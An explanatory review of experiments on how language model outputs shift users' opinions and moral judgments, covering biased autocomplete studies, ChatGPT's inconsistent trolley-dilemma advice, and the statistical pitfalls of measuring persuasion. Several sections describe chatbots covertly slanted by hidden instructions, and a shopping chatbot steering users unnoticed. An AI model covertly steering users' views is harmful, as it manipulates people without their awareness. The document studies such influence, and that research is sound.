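# Evidence that language model outputs shift users' opinions and moral judgments

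## What the experiments measure and how to read their numbers

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. A chatbot is a language model that a person converses with. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on whether using these programs changes people's opinions and moral judgments, and in particular whether people's answers move towards the position in the model's output. They often do, but it is harder to determine how far they move, for how long, and what the movement means for a person's convictions. Conclusions about these questions depend a good deal on the experiment's design.

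A model's words can reach a user as suggested text, when a writing program offers the next phrase and the user accepts it or types over it. They can also be advice, when the model recommends a choice to someone who describes a dilemma, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In other cases a chatbot argues for one side over several turns, as in the experiments that try to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Or the model may simply provide information, when a user asks for facts or a summary and nobody intends to persuade anyone. These routes overlap, since a selection of facts can persuade people as an argument would. But most experiments isolate one route, and a result for suggested text may not hold for advice.

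### Beliefs, attitudes, moral judgments and values

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a secret group planned an attack. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, and researchers usually measure it with a rating on a survey scale. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything that people can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. A moral judgment is a verdict on whether a particular act is right or wrong, or on how acceptable it is. A value is a more general, fairly stable standard, such as honesty or equality, that a person applies across many judgments. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, adds that people rank their values and that the ranking guides them when two values conflict.

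Nearly all the experiments measure beliefs, attitudes or moral judgments, but claims about them sometimes concern values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked people how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A changed rating is a changed moral judgment, and it may reflect a changed value. But the participant might condemn nepotism as firmly as before and now imagine that nobody else wanted the job. To show that a value had changed, a researcher would want to see a lasting change, with judgments shifting together across many cases the chatbot never mentioned, or the person ranking fairness and loyalty differently.

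If values anchor people's judgments, people should at least give the same verdict when they meet the same case twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that when people fail this test, a judgment from a single occasion is weak evidence of any lasting trait. A change in one such judgment is then weak evidence that a trait has changed. Adults' values do change, but slowly. According to *Value incoherence precedes value change*, researchers have traced some changes to upheavals such as immigration or a terror attack, and changes that follow a deliberate intervention may be short-lived. A review of such interventions, *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, concludes that lasting change takes steady, repeated challenge. One ten-minute chat is therefore unlikely to change a value, though hundreds of chats might.

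The word "persuasion" also covers several measurements. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools seven studies whose outcomes include attitude change, support for a policy, intention to act, and how effective participants thought a message was, which can be high even if the message didn't change their views.

### The basic experiment in numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a tax on sugary drinks. Four hundred people rate their support from 0 to 100. A computer then splits them at random. Half of them converse with a chatbot that produces arguments for the tax; the other half, the comparison group, converse with a chatbot about films. Everyone rates the tax again straight afterwards and once more a month later. These are the (invented) average ratings:

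| | Before | Straight after | One month later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation about the tax | 50 | 56 | 53 |
| Conversation about films | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Difference | 0 | 5 | 2 |

It is tempting to say that the chatbot moved people by 6 points. But the comparison group rose by 1 point without reading a word about the tax, perhaps because the first question set people thinking. The treatment effect is the difference between the two changes:

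(56 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 5 points.

Random assignment lets the researcher attribute those 5 points to the conversation. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) describes the standard approach to this problem, which is to estimate the average treatment effect, E(Y₁) − E(Y₀). Y₁ is a person's outcome with the treatment, Y₀ is the same person's outcome without it, and E is the average over everybody. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits that no one has measured, so the comparison group's average can stand in for what the other group would have answered without the conversation. The first rating is not strictly necessary, but it makes the estimate more precise by letting the researcher allow for differences that existed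 from the start.

An effect of 5 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 5% of people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 5 points, or one person in ten by 50. Nor can a reader compare it directly with an effect on a 7-point scale. For that, researchers use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25, then

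d = 5 / 25 = 0.2.

If the ratings follow a bell curve and one person is drawn at random from each group, an effect of that size means the person who discussed the tax gives the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Textbooks often call 0.2 small, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* recommends comparing an effect with others in the literature instead of with fixed benchmarks. It also asks researchers to state which standard deviation they used. This matters because people differ from one another far more than most of them change in ten minutes. The standard deviation of individual changes might be only 10 points, which would give the same 5-point effect a d of 0.5.

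Retention is the share of the initial treatment effect that researchers can still measure at a later follow-up. Here 2 points of the original 5 remain after a month:

2 / 5 = 40%.

The comparison group also has to return for the follow-up. Without it, the researcher would see the treated group at 53, three points above its start, and report 50% retention (3 of the apparent 6 points). Researchers also need to report the original effect with the retention figure, because 40% of a 5-point effect is 2 points, while 40% of a 20-point effect is 8. In a small study, the estimates of both the original and remaining effects are imprecise.

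Every treatment effect is relative to what the comparison group did. The experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) include one group that had an irrelevant conversation and another that read a list of information. Comparison with the first group shows whether the debunking dialogue reduces belief at all, while comparison with the second is a much harder test because the dialogue has to reduce belief more than reading a list does.

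### Three ways a shift can mislead

A demand effect is a change in answers that arises because participants guess what the researchers want, not because their views moved. For example, someone who has just spent ten minutes reading a chatbot's case for a sugar tax can guess why the next question is about a sugar tax. A comparison group that chatted about films does not remove the effect, because its members had nothing to guess. The findings on how much this matters are fairly reassuring. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from recent tests that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which draws on studies with over 12,000 participants, argues that online surveys have features that protect them. However, a conversation that presses one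 side for several turns probably reveals more about the study's purpose than a survey question does, so these findings may not fully apply. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking again weeks later or by measuring a choice that costs the participant money. One of the four studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used the share of a £1 bonus that people gave to a charity as its main outcome.

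Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme first ratings to be followed by less extreme ones, even when nothing has influenced the rater. For example, a woman who would usually rate an act 6 out of 9 for immorality might give it an 8 on a bad morning and a 6 the following week. If a chatbot argued for leniency in between, her return to 6 would look like persuasion. *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the problem is worse when measurement error is larger and when researchers select people by their first score.

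*The need to control for regression to the mean* (Yu and Chen, 2015) shows how much regression to the mean can look like conformity. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces. They were told that a box on the screen held other students' average rating, but that they would not be able to see it. These group ratings were in fact generated by a computer. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, a standard analysis showed that their ratings had moved towards the group ratings they had never seen. The computer had tended to put the group ratings below the students' high ratings and above their low ones, so ratings that drifted back to the middle also moved towards the group's. The effect vanished when Yu and Chen compared faces that had received similar first ratings.

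In a chatbot experiment, regression to the mean can look like persuasion whenever the direction of the argument depends on the participant's first answer. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to push high ratings down and low ratings up, and they report that further checks ruled out regression to the mean. A comparison condition solves the problem only if its ratings start out equally extreme.

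Participants who drop out before the final question can also bias the result. Suppose that 100 participants talk to a chatbot. Of these, 80 do not change their opinion, 10 move 20 points towards the chatbot's position, and 10 find it so irritating that they move 20 points away. The average change is zero, but if the irritated 10 leave before the final question, the remaining 90 show an average shift of 2.2 points towards the chatbot's position. Researchers can introduce the same kind of bias by discarding participants who, for example, failed an attention check after the conversation. In either case the treatment and control groups are no longer comparable, and Montgomery and colleagues show that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. They examined 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 had dropped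 cases or adjusted their analysis based on something the treatment could have affected.

Dropout in chatbot studies is usually low, but it sometimes differs between groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with almost 77,000 participants, reports that between 1.7% and 3.5% dropped out after assignment. In one experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold*, 32 people left the debunking dialogue, 3 left the irrelevant conversation, and none left the group with the list. *Just the Facts* (2026) attributes 8 of the 26 dropouts in one of its studies to a failed connection that prevented participants from receiving any message from the model. Excluding those cases, dropout was still higher in the standard treatment (3.7%, against about 1% elsewhere).

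Researchers commonly handle dropouts in one of two ways. They can enter each missing person's first rating as the final one, which assumes that the conversation did not change the views of those who left. Or they can calculate Lee bounds by deleting the most extreme answers from the group that lost fewer people, until both groups have lost the same share, to see how much the result could change. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* applies both, and its significant effects keep the same sign.

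### Change without direction

People also change their answers for no visible reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge the same six life-and-death dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart, with no persuasion in between. On a 7-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.93 points, and 14% crossed the midpoint. Averaged over all ratings, including those that stayed the same, the change was almost a full point. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues had people make the same choices between two kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People departed from their own more usual choice about 10–18% of the time in the controversial cases, and about 1% of the time or less in the uncontroversial cases of the larger study. The noise is therefore worst on contested questions, which persuasion experiments tend to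 use.

Averaging the size of individual changes, regardless of direction, overstates influence because people's ratings vary anyway. If 50 people go up by 10 points and 50 go down by 10, the average size of the change is 10 and the net movement is zero. A study that reported only that people "changed their ratings by a point after talking to a chatbot" may have measured only this ordinary variation. It is better to count movement towards the model's position as positive and movement away from it as negative, take the average, and subtract the comparison group's average. This method would still miss the influence of a chatbot that moved half its users one way and half the other equally, since the changes would average to zero. To catch that case, researchers can check whether the average size of the change, regardless of direction, is larger in the treated group than in the comparison group.

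### Who chose the position

A persuasion-instructed model is one that experimenters have told to move the user towards a set position. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used such models as chatbots, which argued for immigration or against the minimum wage regardless of what the participant thought. A default output is what a model produces when nobody has told it to take a side.

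Experiments with models instructed to persuade show how much a company, government or campaign could shift opinions by giving a chatbot similar instructions, provided people kept talking to it. They do not show how asking an ordinary chatbot an ordinary question affects someone's views. To find that out, researchers have to study default outputs, which may lean in different directions on different topics and not at all on some. Some designs fit neither category well. For example, a writing assistant may be instructed only to suggest the next few words, even though the experimenters have chosen which opinion those words will favour.

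## Writing with a biased assistant

Many email programs and word processors now offer to finish a person's sentence. If the model produces one opinion more often than another, people may write things they would not have written alone, and perhaps come to believe them. Researchers already knew that a slant in suggested text carries over into the reviews people write of films and restaurants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the first experiment on whether slanted suggestions also change people's own opinions about a public issue.

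### One question, two slants

Researchers recruited 1,506 adults in the United States, showed them a mock Reddit discussion page, and asked them to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third, picked at random, wrote alone. Another third had an assistant set to favour social media, and the rest had one set to criticise it.

The assistant ran on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. When a participant stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the program requested a continuation, which appeared in grey letter by letter after the participant's last word. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing. To slant the suggestions, the researchers put a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When a participant argued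 firmly for the other side, however, the continuations supported the participant's view instead, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side, as did 62% of its endings for sentences that participants had begun.

Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good for society, and participants with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These results come from 500 judges, who labelled each of the essays' 9,223 sentences as arguing that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither. People who wrote alone were slightly critical, with 38% of their sentences arguing that social media is bad and 28% that it is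 good. Each assistant moved the average essay by a Cohen's d of about 0.5.

Convenience probably explains some of this, since paid participants gain by finishing quickly. The gap between assisted and unassisted essays was widest among people who spent less than 160 seconds writing, and still about half as wide among those who took four to six minutes. Participants with the assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, and combined their own words with its suggestions in the rest.

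Because the essays could have changed without anyone's opinion changing, the researchers also asked everyone, after the writing task but not immediately after, whether social media is good for society. In the group that wrote alone, 35% said it was, compared with 45% in the group with the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way (d = 0.19). Each assistant moved opinions less than half as far as it moved the essays. The comparison group had no assistant, and using any assistant might make people warmer towards technology, but that cannot explain why the two assistants moved people in opposite directions.

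When the researchers asked participants what they thought the study was about, only 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, so a demand effect is not the most likely explanation either. One weakness of the study is that nobody rated social media before writing. Jakesch and colleagues feared that people who had stated a view would feel committed to it, so they asked participants at the end to recall their earlier opinions. The assistants affected these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so comparisons between writers who already agreed with the assistant and those who did not rely on a slightly distorted measure.

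With that reservation, participants were less likely to notice the assistant's slant when they agreed with it. Among those who agreed, 10% said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. A smaller study of film reviews, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), found the same pattern in interviews. Writers who shared the system's slant recognised it only when the researchers told them, and one who had seen mostly negative suggestions had assumed that the system "knew" the film was bad.

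Few people thought that the assistant had affected them. About a third of those who agreed with it, and a fifth of those who did not, said that it had inspired or changed their argument. Many of the others were probably wrong about its effect on their essays, but most could have been right that it had not changed their opinions. The survey result of 45% against 35% would arise if only one person in ten had changed their answer.

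### Harder topics and failed warnings

Jakesch and colleagues had chosen social media as a topic partly because few people hold entrenched views on it. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues applied the method to more divisive questions in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

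In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), one group wrote alone and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the purpose of the study.

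People answered on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that those who had written with the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone. Half a point would be a Cohen's d of 0.4 if the standard deviation were 1.25 points, and 0.33 if it were 1.5. The shift was larger than in the group that had only read the list, so the way people encountered the arguments mattered as well as their content.

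The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, which the 2023 design had not done. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. GPT-4 generated the suggestions, which the researchers set to lean liberal on some topics and conservative on others. For instance, someone who began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view" might see a continuation saying that it should be illegal because the Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. Participants moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the comparison group did not move. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this, because the direction of the slant depended on the topic and not on the participant's first answer.

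Few people noticed the bias this time either, and roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers had expected people who knew about the bias to resist it, so in the second experiment they told some participants before writing that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the advance warning's failure was very surprising, since similar measures have worked against misinformation. With about 1,100 people spread over several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it should have shown an effect if the warning had prevented most of the shift. Warning people about the bias was also a stronger measure than telling them only that a machine wrote the text, which researchers have tried with moral advice.

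*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a similar result from an online shopping experiment. Fewer than one in four participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards particular products, and participants largely kept their choices after learning about it.

### Believing what one has written

One explanation for the shift is self-persuasion. The suggestion changes what a person writes, and the person's opinion then moves to match the text. Psychologists have long known that the second step can happen without a computer, and Williams-Ceci lists three accounts of it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, a person who doubts the value of standardized tests but has just written in their favour finds the mismatch uncomfortable and adjusts the stated opinion to remove it. According to self-perception theory, someone without a firm view infers her opinion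 from what she has written. The third account is biased scanning, in which writing for one side brings that side's reasons to mind, and the person still remembers them when answering the survey question.

Writing with the suggestions had more effect than reading the same arguments in a list, as we would expect if self-persuasion is at work. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the influence comes partly from people putting the slanted views into their own text. But people read the list only once, before starting, whereas the suggestions kept appearing while they wrote, right where they were looking, and were fitted to the sentence they were working on. This repeated and well-timed exposure may explain some of the extra effect. A cleaner test would show people the same suggestions at the same moments without letting them use any of the words in their essays.

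About 30% of the assisted participants in the standardized testing experiment accepted no suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. This finding is harder to interpret because they were not a random sample of the participants. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing started further from the assistant's position than the average person who wrote alone, and comparing final answers would understate how far they moved. They may also have differed in ways that inflate the estimate. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds only by adopting the assistant's words.

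Jakesch and colleagues also cite, as evidence for self-persuasion, the model's strong influence on participants who accepted many suggestions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people accept more suggestions from an assistant whose suggestions match their existing views, so frequent acceptance partly reflects the opinions they started with.

### Reacting instead of thinking

The people who refused suggestions are easier to explain if the suggestions affect what people think about before they affect what people write. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then replayed each session and paused at particular moments to ask what the writer had been thinking.

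The interviews suggest that writers adopt the assistant's points in several steps. When a writer pauses to think of the next point, a finished sentence appears within a second or two, and reading it interrupts their thinking. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. The writer then decides whether the sentence is acceptable, which takes less effort than deciding what to say. Many participants accepted anything that did not contradict their views. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Finally, the writer rewords the sentence or adds examples from personal experience, which makes the point their own. Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or delete any suggestion, but they could not consider ideas that the interruptions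 had kept them from having.

Rejected suggestions could also steer an essay. Two participants disliked the positive suggestions they were shown and wrote rebuttals, so the suggestions still determined what they wrote about. If self-persuasion works, though, someone who spends five minutes arguing against the assistant should end up further from its position.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 recorded sessions from the 2023 experiment to see whether the pattern held in a larger group. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a session that lasted just over four minutes. The researchers also simulated when suggestions would have appeared to people writing alone, and found that they would have been on screen for 72 seconds in total. They attribute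 the difference to time spent considering the suggestions.

They also used a language model to sort the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and staying in touch with family. If a participant saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. In the text that participants wrote themselves rather than accepted from the assistant, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. For example, if 10% of people would have mentioned loneliness unprompted (an invented figure), multiplying the odds by 3.97 would raise that to about 31%, and multiplying by 1.65 would raise it to about 15%.

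These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence on the choice of topic. The model continued whatever the participant had already typed, so a person who started writing about loneliness was likely to see suggestions about loneliness. The ratios therefore mix the assistant's influence on the participant with the participant's influence on the assistant. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and it also suggests that the assistant influenced topic choice. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and isolation than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable assistant devoted more to global connections.

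There is good evidence that suggestions change which ideas people write about. It is plausible, but untested, that this change in ideas then changes their opinions. A person who has spent five minutes writing about bullying and none writing about old friends has mostly bad things in mind when answering the survey, much as biased scanning would predict. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal, and their large dataset is the one from 2023, so it cannot count as a second confirmation of the original result. An experiment could test directly whether the change in ideas affects opinions by having half the participants note down their own points before the assistant starts. Mor Naaman, a co-author of all three studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his.

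### Learning from the suggestions

Writers' opinions may also shift through ordinary persuasion, because they learn something from the suggestions. A suggestion may contain a good argument that the writer had not considered, or the writer may treat it as a sign of what knowledgeable people think.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect. They reason that if the arguments had gradually convinced people, the essays should have drifted towards the assistant's side, but the slant was there from the first sentence and stayed about the same throughout. However, the essays contain text that people accepted from the assistant, so the early slant may show only that they accepted words early on, and is weak evidence of when or why their opinions changed. The researchers also point out that most participants were unaware of the assistant's slant. Those participants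 may still have learned from its arguments, since people can take in a sound argument without noticing that they have seen none for the other side.

The interviews contain some fairly clear cases of learning. One participant said he would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on his own, and another said a suggestion had convinced her that the disadvantages were greater. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, a reviewer who had not thought a film especially bad grew more negative while writing and said of the suggestions, "I was convinced". In the standardized testing experiment, the list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, which implies that information alone does not explain the whole effect, though it may have contributed.

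In the 2023 study, 84% of participants who agreed with the assistant said that it was knowledgeable and had expertise, and only 15% of those who disagreed with it said that it was not. In the interviews, some people took its polished sentences as a sign that it knew the subject. But few comments in the 2023 study suggested that people felt obliged to go along with the assistant, as they might with a human partner.

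The failed warnings help answer this last question more than the others. They are evidence against simple trust in the assistant, because people who shifted for that reason should have shifted less once they learned it was biased. Self-persuasion, displaced ideas and learning all remain possible explanations. A warning about the assistant gave people no reason to doubt what they had written themselves, and it didn't supply the ideas they had failed to have. It also didn't refute good arguments, since the constitutional case against the death penalty is no weaker when it comes from a biased program.

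### Weaker slants and longer intervals

In all three studies, the researchers deliberately slanted the assistants, in the 2023 case as strongly as they could, to find out what such a tool can do. A hidden instruction of one or two sentences was enough. Without such instructions, an assistant will usually favor one side less consistently, but it may still not be neutral. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people's revisions of their own essays with revisions by several language models. The human edits were small and went in many directions, while every model's edits moved the essays in the same direction. This finding concerns the text of the essays and does not show whether the writers' opinions changed.

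The length of the suggestions may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier evidence that suggestions influence opinions more when they run to whole paragraphs. In an experiment by Baumler and Daumé, described in *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), the assistant offered single words that ran against gender stereotypes, but the stories people wrote with it remained stereotyped. Single words may be too little to have an effect, or stereotypes may be harder to shift than an opinion about fracking. People now often ask a chatbot for a full paragraph instead of the next few words, and they seem to leave most of it alone. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that 1,501 British adults who received AI-written paragraphs expressing their political opinions edited them only 23% of the time. Someone who barely changes a paragraph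 has less chance to persuade herself by writing it, so the effects of autocomplete may not carry over to full paragraphs.

The evidence for the opinion shift itself comes from one line of research. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman all worked on the 2023 experiment, its 2026 successor and the study of reactive writing. Large samples and preregistration make the basic result fairly secure, but a replication by an unconnected team would be useful, preferably with an assistant that people use for their real correspondence.

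Nobody knows how long the shift lasts. In both the 2023 and 2026 experiments, participants wrote one short essay and answered the survey in the same session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was "likely transient", but they said this when discussing the ethics of the study and had not measured how long it lasted. They also point out that people use real assistants repeatedly, which a single session cannot reproduce. Ten essays with the same slant might produce ten times the shift, the first might produce nearly all of it, or people might grow tired of the suggestions and stop reading them.

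## Moral advice from a chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot whether an act is right can see that the answer is an opinion, so we might expect more resistance than when a writing assistant offers opinions nobody asked for, especially where lives are at stake. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested this three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

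### Opposite advice on one dilemma

On 14 December 2022, Krügel and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it, and the researchers kept three of each. They call ChatGPT's moral stance random, and a commentator for Science Media Centre España agreed, although they do not report how often each answer came up.

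A week later they showed the answers to people in the United States recruited online. Each participant considered one of two versions of the trolley dilemma. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although both actions kill one person to save five.

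Before judging, participants read a screenshot of one of the six answers. Some were told that it came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot", while others were told that the same text came from a moral advisor. A computer assigned each participant to one of 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer.

The advice moved judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge case it flipped the majority. The team's later preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives the percentages of people who thought it right to push the stranger:

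| Named source | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |

Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew that a chatbot had written it. That is a fair summary of the switch case. In the bridge case, the gap was about a third smaller when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty if the source did not matter. The label may have weakened the advice somewhat, but the advice clearly still influenced people, since 38 points is a very large effect for one paragraph.

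### What people think they would have said

After giving their verdict, participants said whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, and 80% said yes. That answer could be accurate for most of them even if the advice had an effect. If 44% of the people who read ChatGPT's advice about the bridge would have approved of pushing without it, then the advice to push raised approval by 19 percentage points (from 44% to 63%), and the advice against pushing lowered it by 19 points (from 44% to 25%). In each group, 81% would have been right to say that the advice made no difference to their verdict.

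Better evidence comes from comparing the judgments people said they would have made without the advice. There were only two possible verdicts, so those who said yes were reporting the same verdict and those who said no were reporting the opposite one. If people could tell when the advice had swayed them, these hypothetical judgments would be the same in both randomly assigned groups, at 44% in this example. Instead, in both dilemmas and for both sources, they leaned towards whichever advice people had read. The lean was measurably weaker than in the actual judgments only for the human advisor in the bridge case. Many people whom the advice had moved apparently believed they had held that view all along.

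Participants had less confidence in the others than in themselves. Only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

### The people who failed the checks

All these results come from 767 of the 1,851 people Krügel and colleagues recruited. At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants who had given the advice and which side it took, and they excluded the 59% who got either answer wrong. This is understandable, because the judgments of people who never took in the advice provide little evidence of its influence. The researchers had also preregistered the rule, so they did not choose it to suit the results.

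But preregistration does not restore random assignment. The computer assigned 1,851 people at random, but the 767 were those who remembered what they had read, and people may remember advice better when they agree with it. Montgomery and colleagues warn against this kind of exclusion. Suppose the advice has no influence and half of all participants approve of the sacrifice whatever they read. Suppose also that 60% of those who agree with the advice pass the checks, but only 40% of those who disagree do. Out of 100 people who read advice in favour, 30 who approve and 20 who disapprove remain, so approval appears to be 60%. Out of 100 who read advice against, it appears to be 40%, so the exclusions alone produce an apparent effect of 20 points.

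The advice probably did influence people, but by less than the published figures suggest. Without any influence, a result of 63% against 25% would require people who agreed with the advice to pass the checks more than twice as often as people who disagreed. The moral advisor's 72% against 17% would require them to pass about three and a half times as often. A question about which side a paragraph took is unlikely to produce differences that large. An analysis of all 1,851 participants would show how much smaller the influence was, but the article gives results only for the 767 who passed.

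The team's next experiment may also have excluded participants unevenly. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* analysed 681 people who had read advice for the sacrifice and 588 who had read advice against it. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each side, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times.

### Whether there was a view to change

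A change of verdict means less if the person had no settled view to begin with. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that about half of people's ratings of life-and-death dilemmas changed within roughly a week without anyone advising them. Every participant in the 2023 experiment read advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice for the sacrifice, the advice against it, or both had an effect.

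Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a comparison group of 111 Japanese adults who read no advice. Of these, 50.5% thought it right to pull the lever in the switch case, and 22.5% thought it right to push the person off the bridge. Another 1,814 people then each answered one of four questions after reading a recommendation that GPT-4 had written, which Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. Ikeda chose recommendations that a panel of students had found about equally persuasive.

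In the switch case, answers moved in whichever direction the advice pointed, but in the bridge case they did not detectably move. With about 110 people in each group, a gap close to 38 points in the bridge case would have been hard to miss.

Unadvised opinion was evenly split on the switch and lopsided on the bridge, but another of Ikeda's questions suggests that advice can work even when opinion is lopsided. Participants chose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Without advice, only 21.6% chose the man, and advice to choose him raised that share. Ikeda suggests that pushing someone to their death arouses a revulsion that logical advice does not affect, and that Japanese participants may be especially hard to persuade out of it. That might explain the difference from the American result, but so might the different texts or the exclusions in the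 2023 study. The comparison with unadvised opinion is also rough, because the 111 people who received no advice took a separate survey a few weeks earlier. The comparison between opposite recommendations avoids this problem because Ikeda assigned them at random.

In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff had people decide before and after reading advice. They often changed their first choice when the advice opposed it, particularly if they had chosen to sacrifice one person for the greater good. This suggests that people hold to a refusal to sacrifice someone more firmly than to a willingness to do so, which fits Ikeda's bridge result better than the American one.

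Ikeda found an exception when participants chose between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year. Advice from an economics expert shifted their choices in either direction, but advice from ChatGPT shifted them only when it recommended waiting. Participants may have distrusted a machine that recommended the smaller sum.

### Knowing that a machine wrote it

People say they would rather get moral advice from a human. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) measured this preference in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, using dilemmas more like those people actually face. They took twenty from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters, and had GPT-4 write its own answers. They first showed the model one of Appiah's replies to keep the style similar.

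The researchers divided 642 people into three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas and preferred advice from an AI to advice from a human expert 27.4% of the time. The second read both answers with the sources named and picked the AI's 46.8% of the time. The third read the same answers without the sources named and picked the AI's 53.7% of the time.

Reading the advice may not explain all of the rise from 27% to 47%, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, because the question also changed. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, and the second said which answer was more useful. The comparison between the second and third groups is cleaner, and it shows that the label lowered preference for the AI by about 7 points. In four of the twenty dilemmas, people liked the AI less once they had read its advice. These were mostly less serious matters, such as whether to move someone's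 unattended beach gear, and Appiah had said plainly what to do while GPT-4 had stayed abstract.

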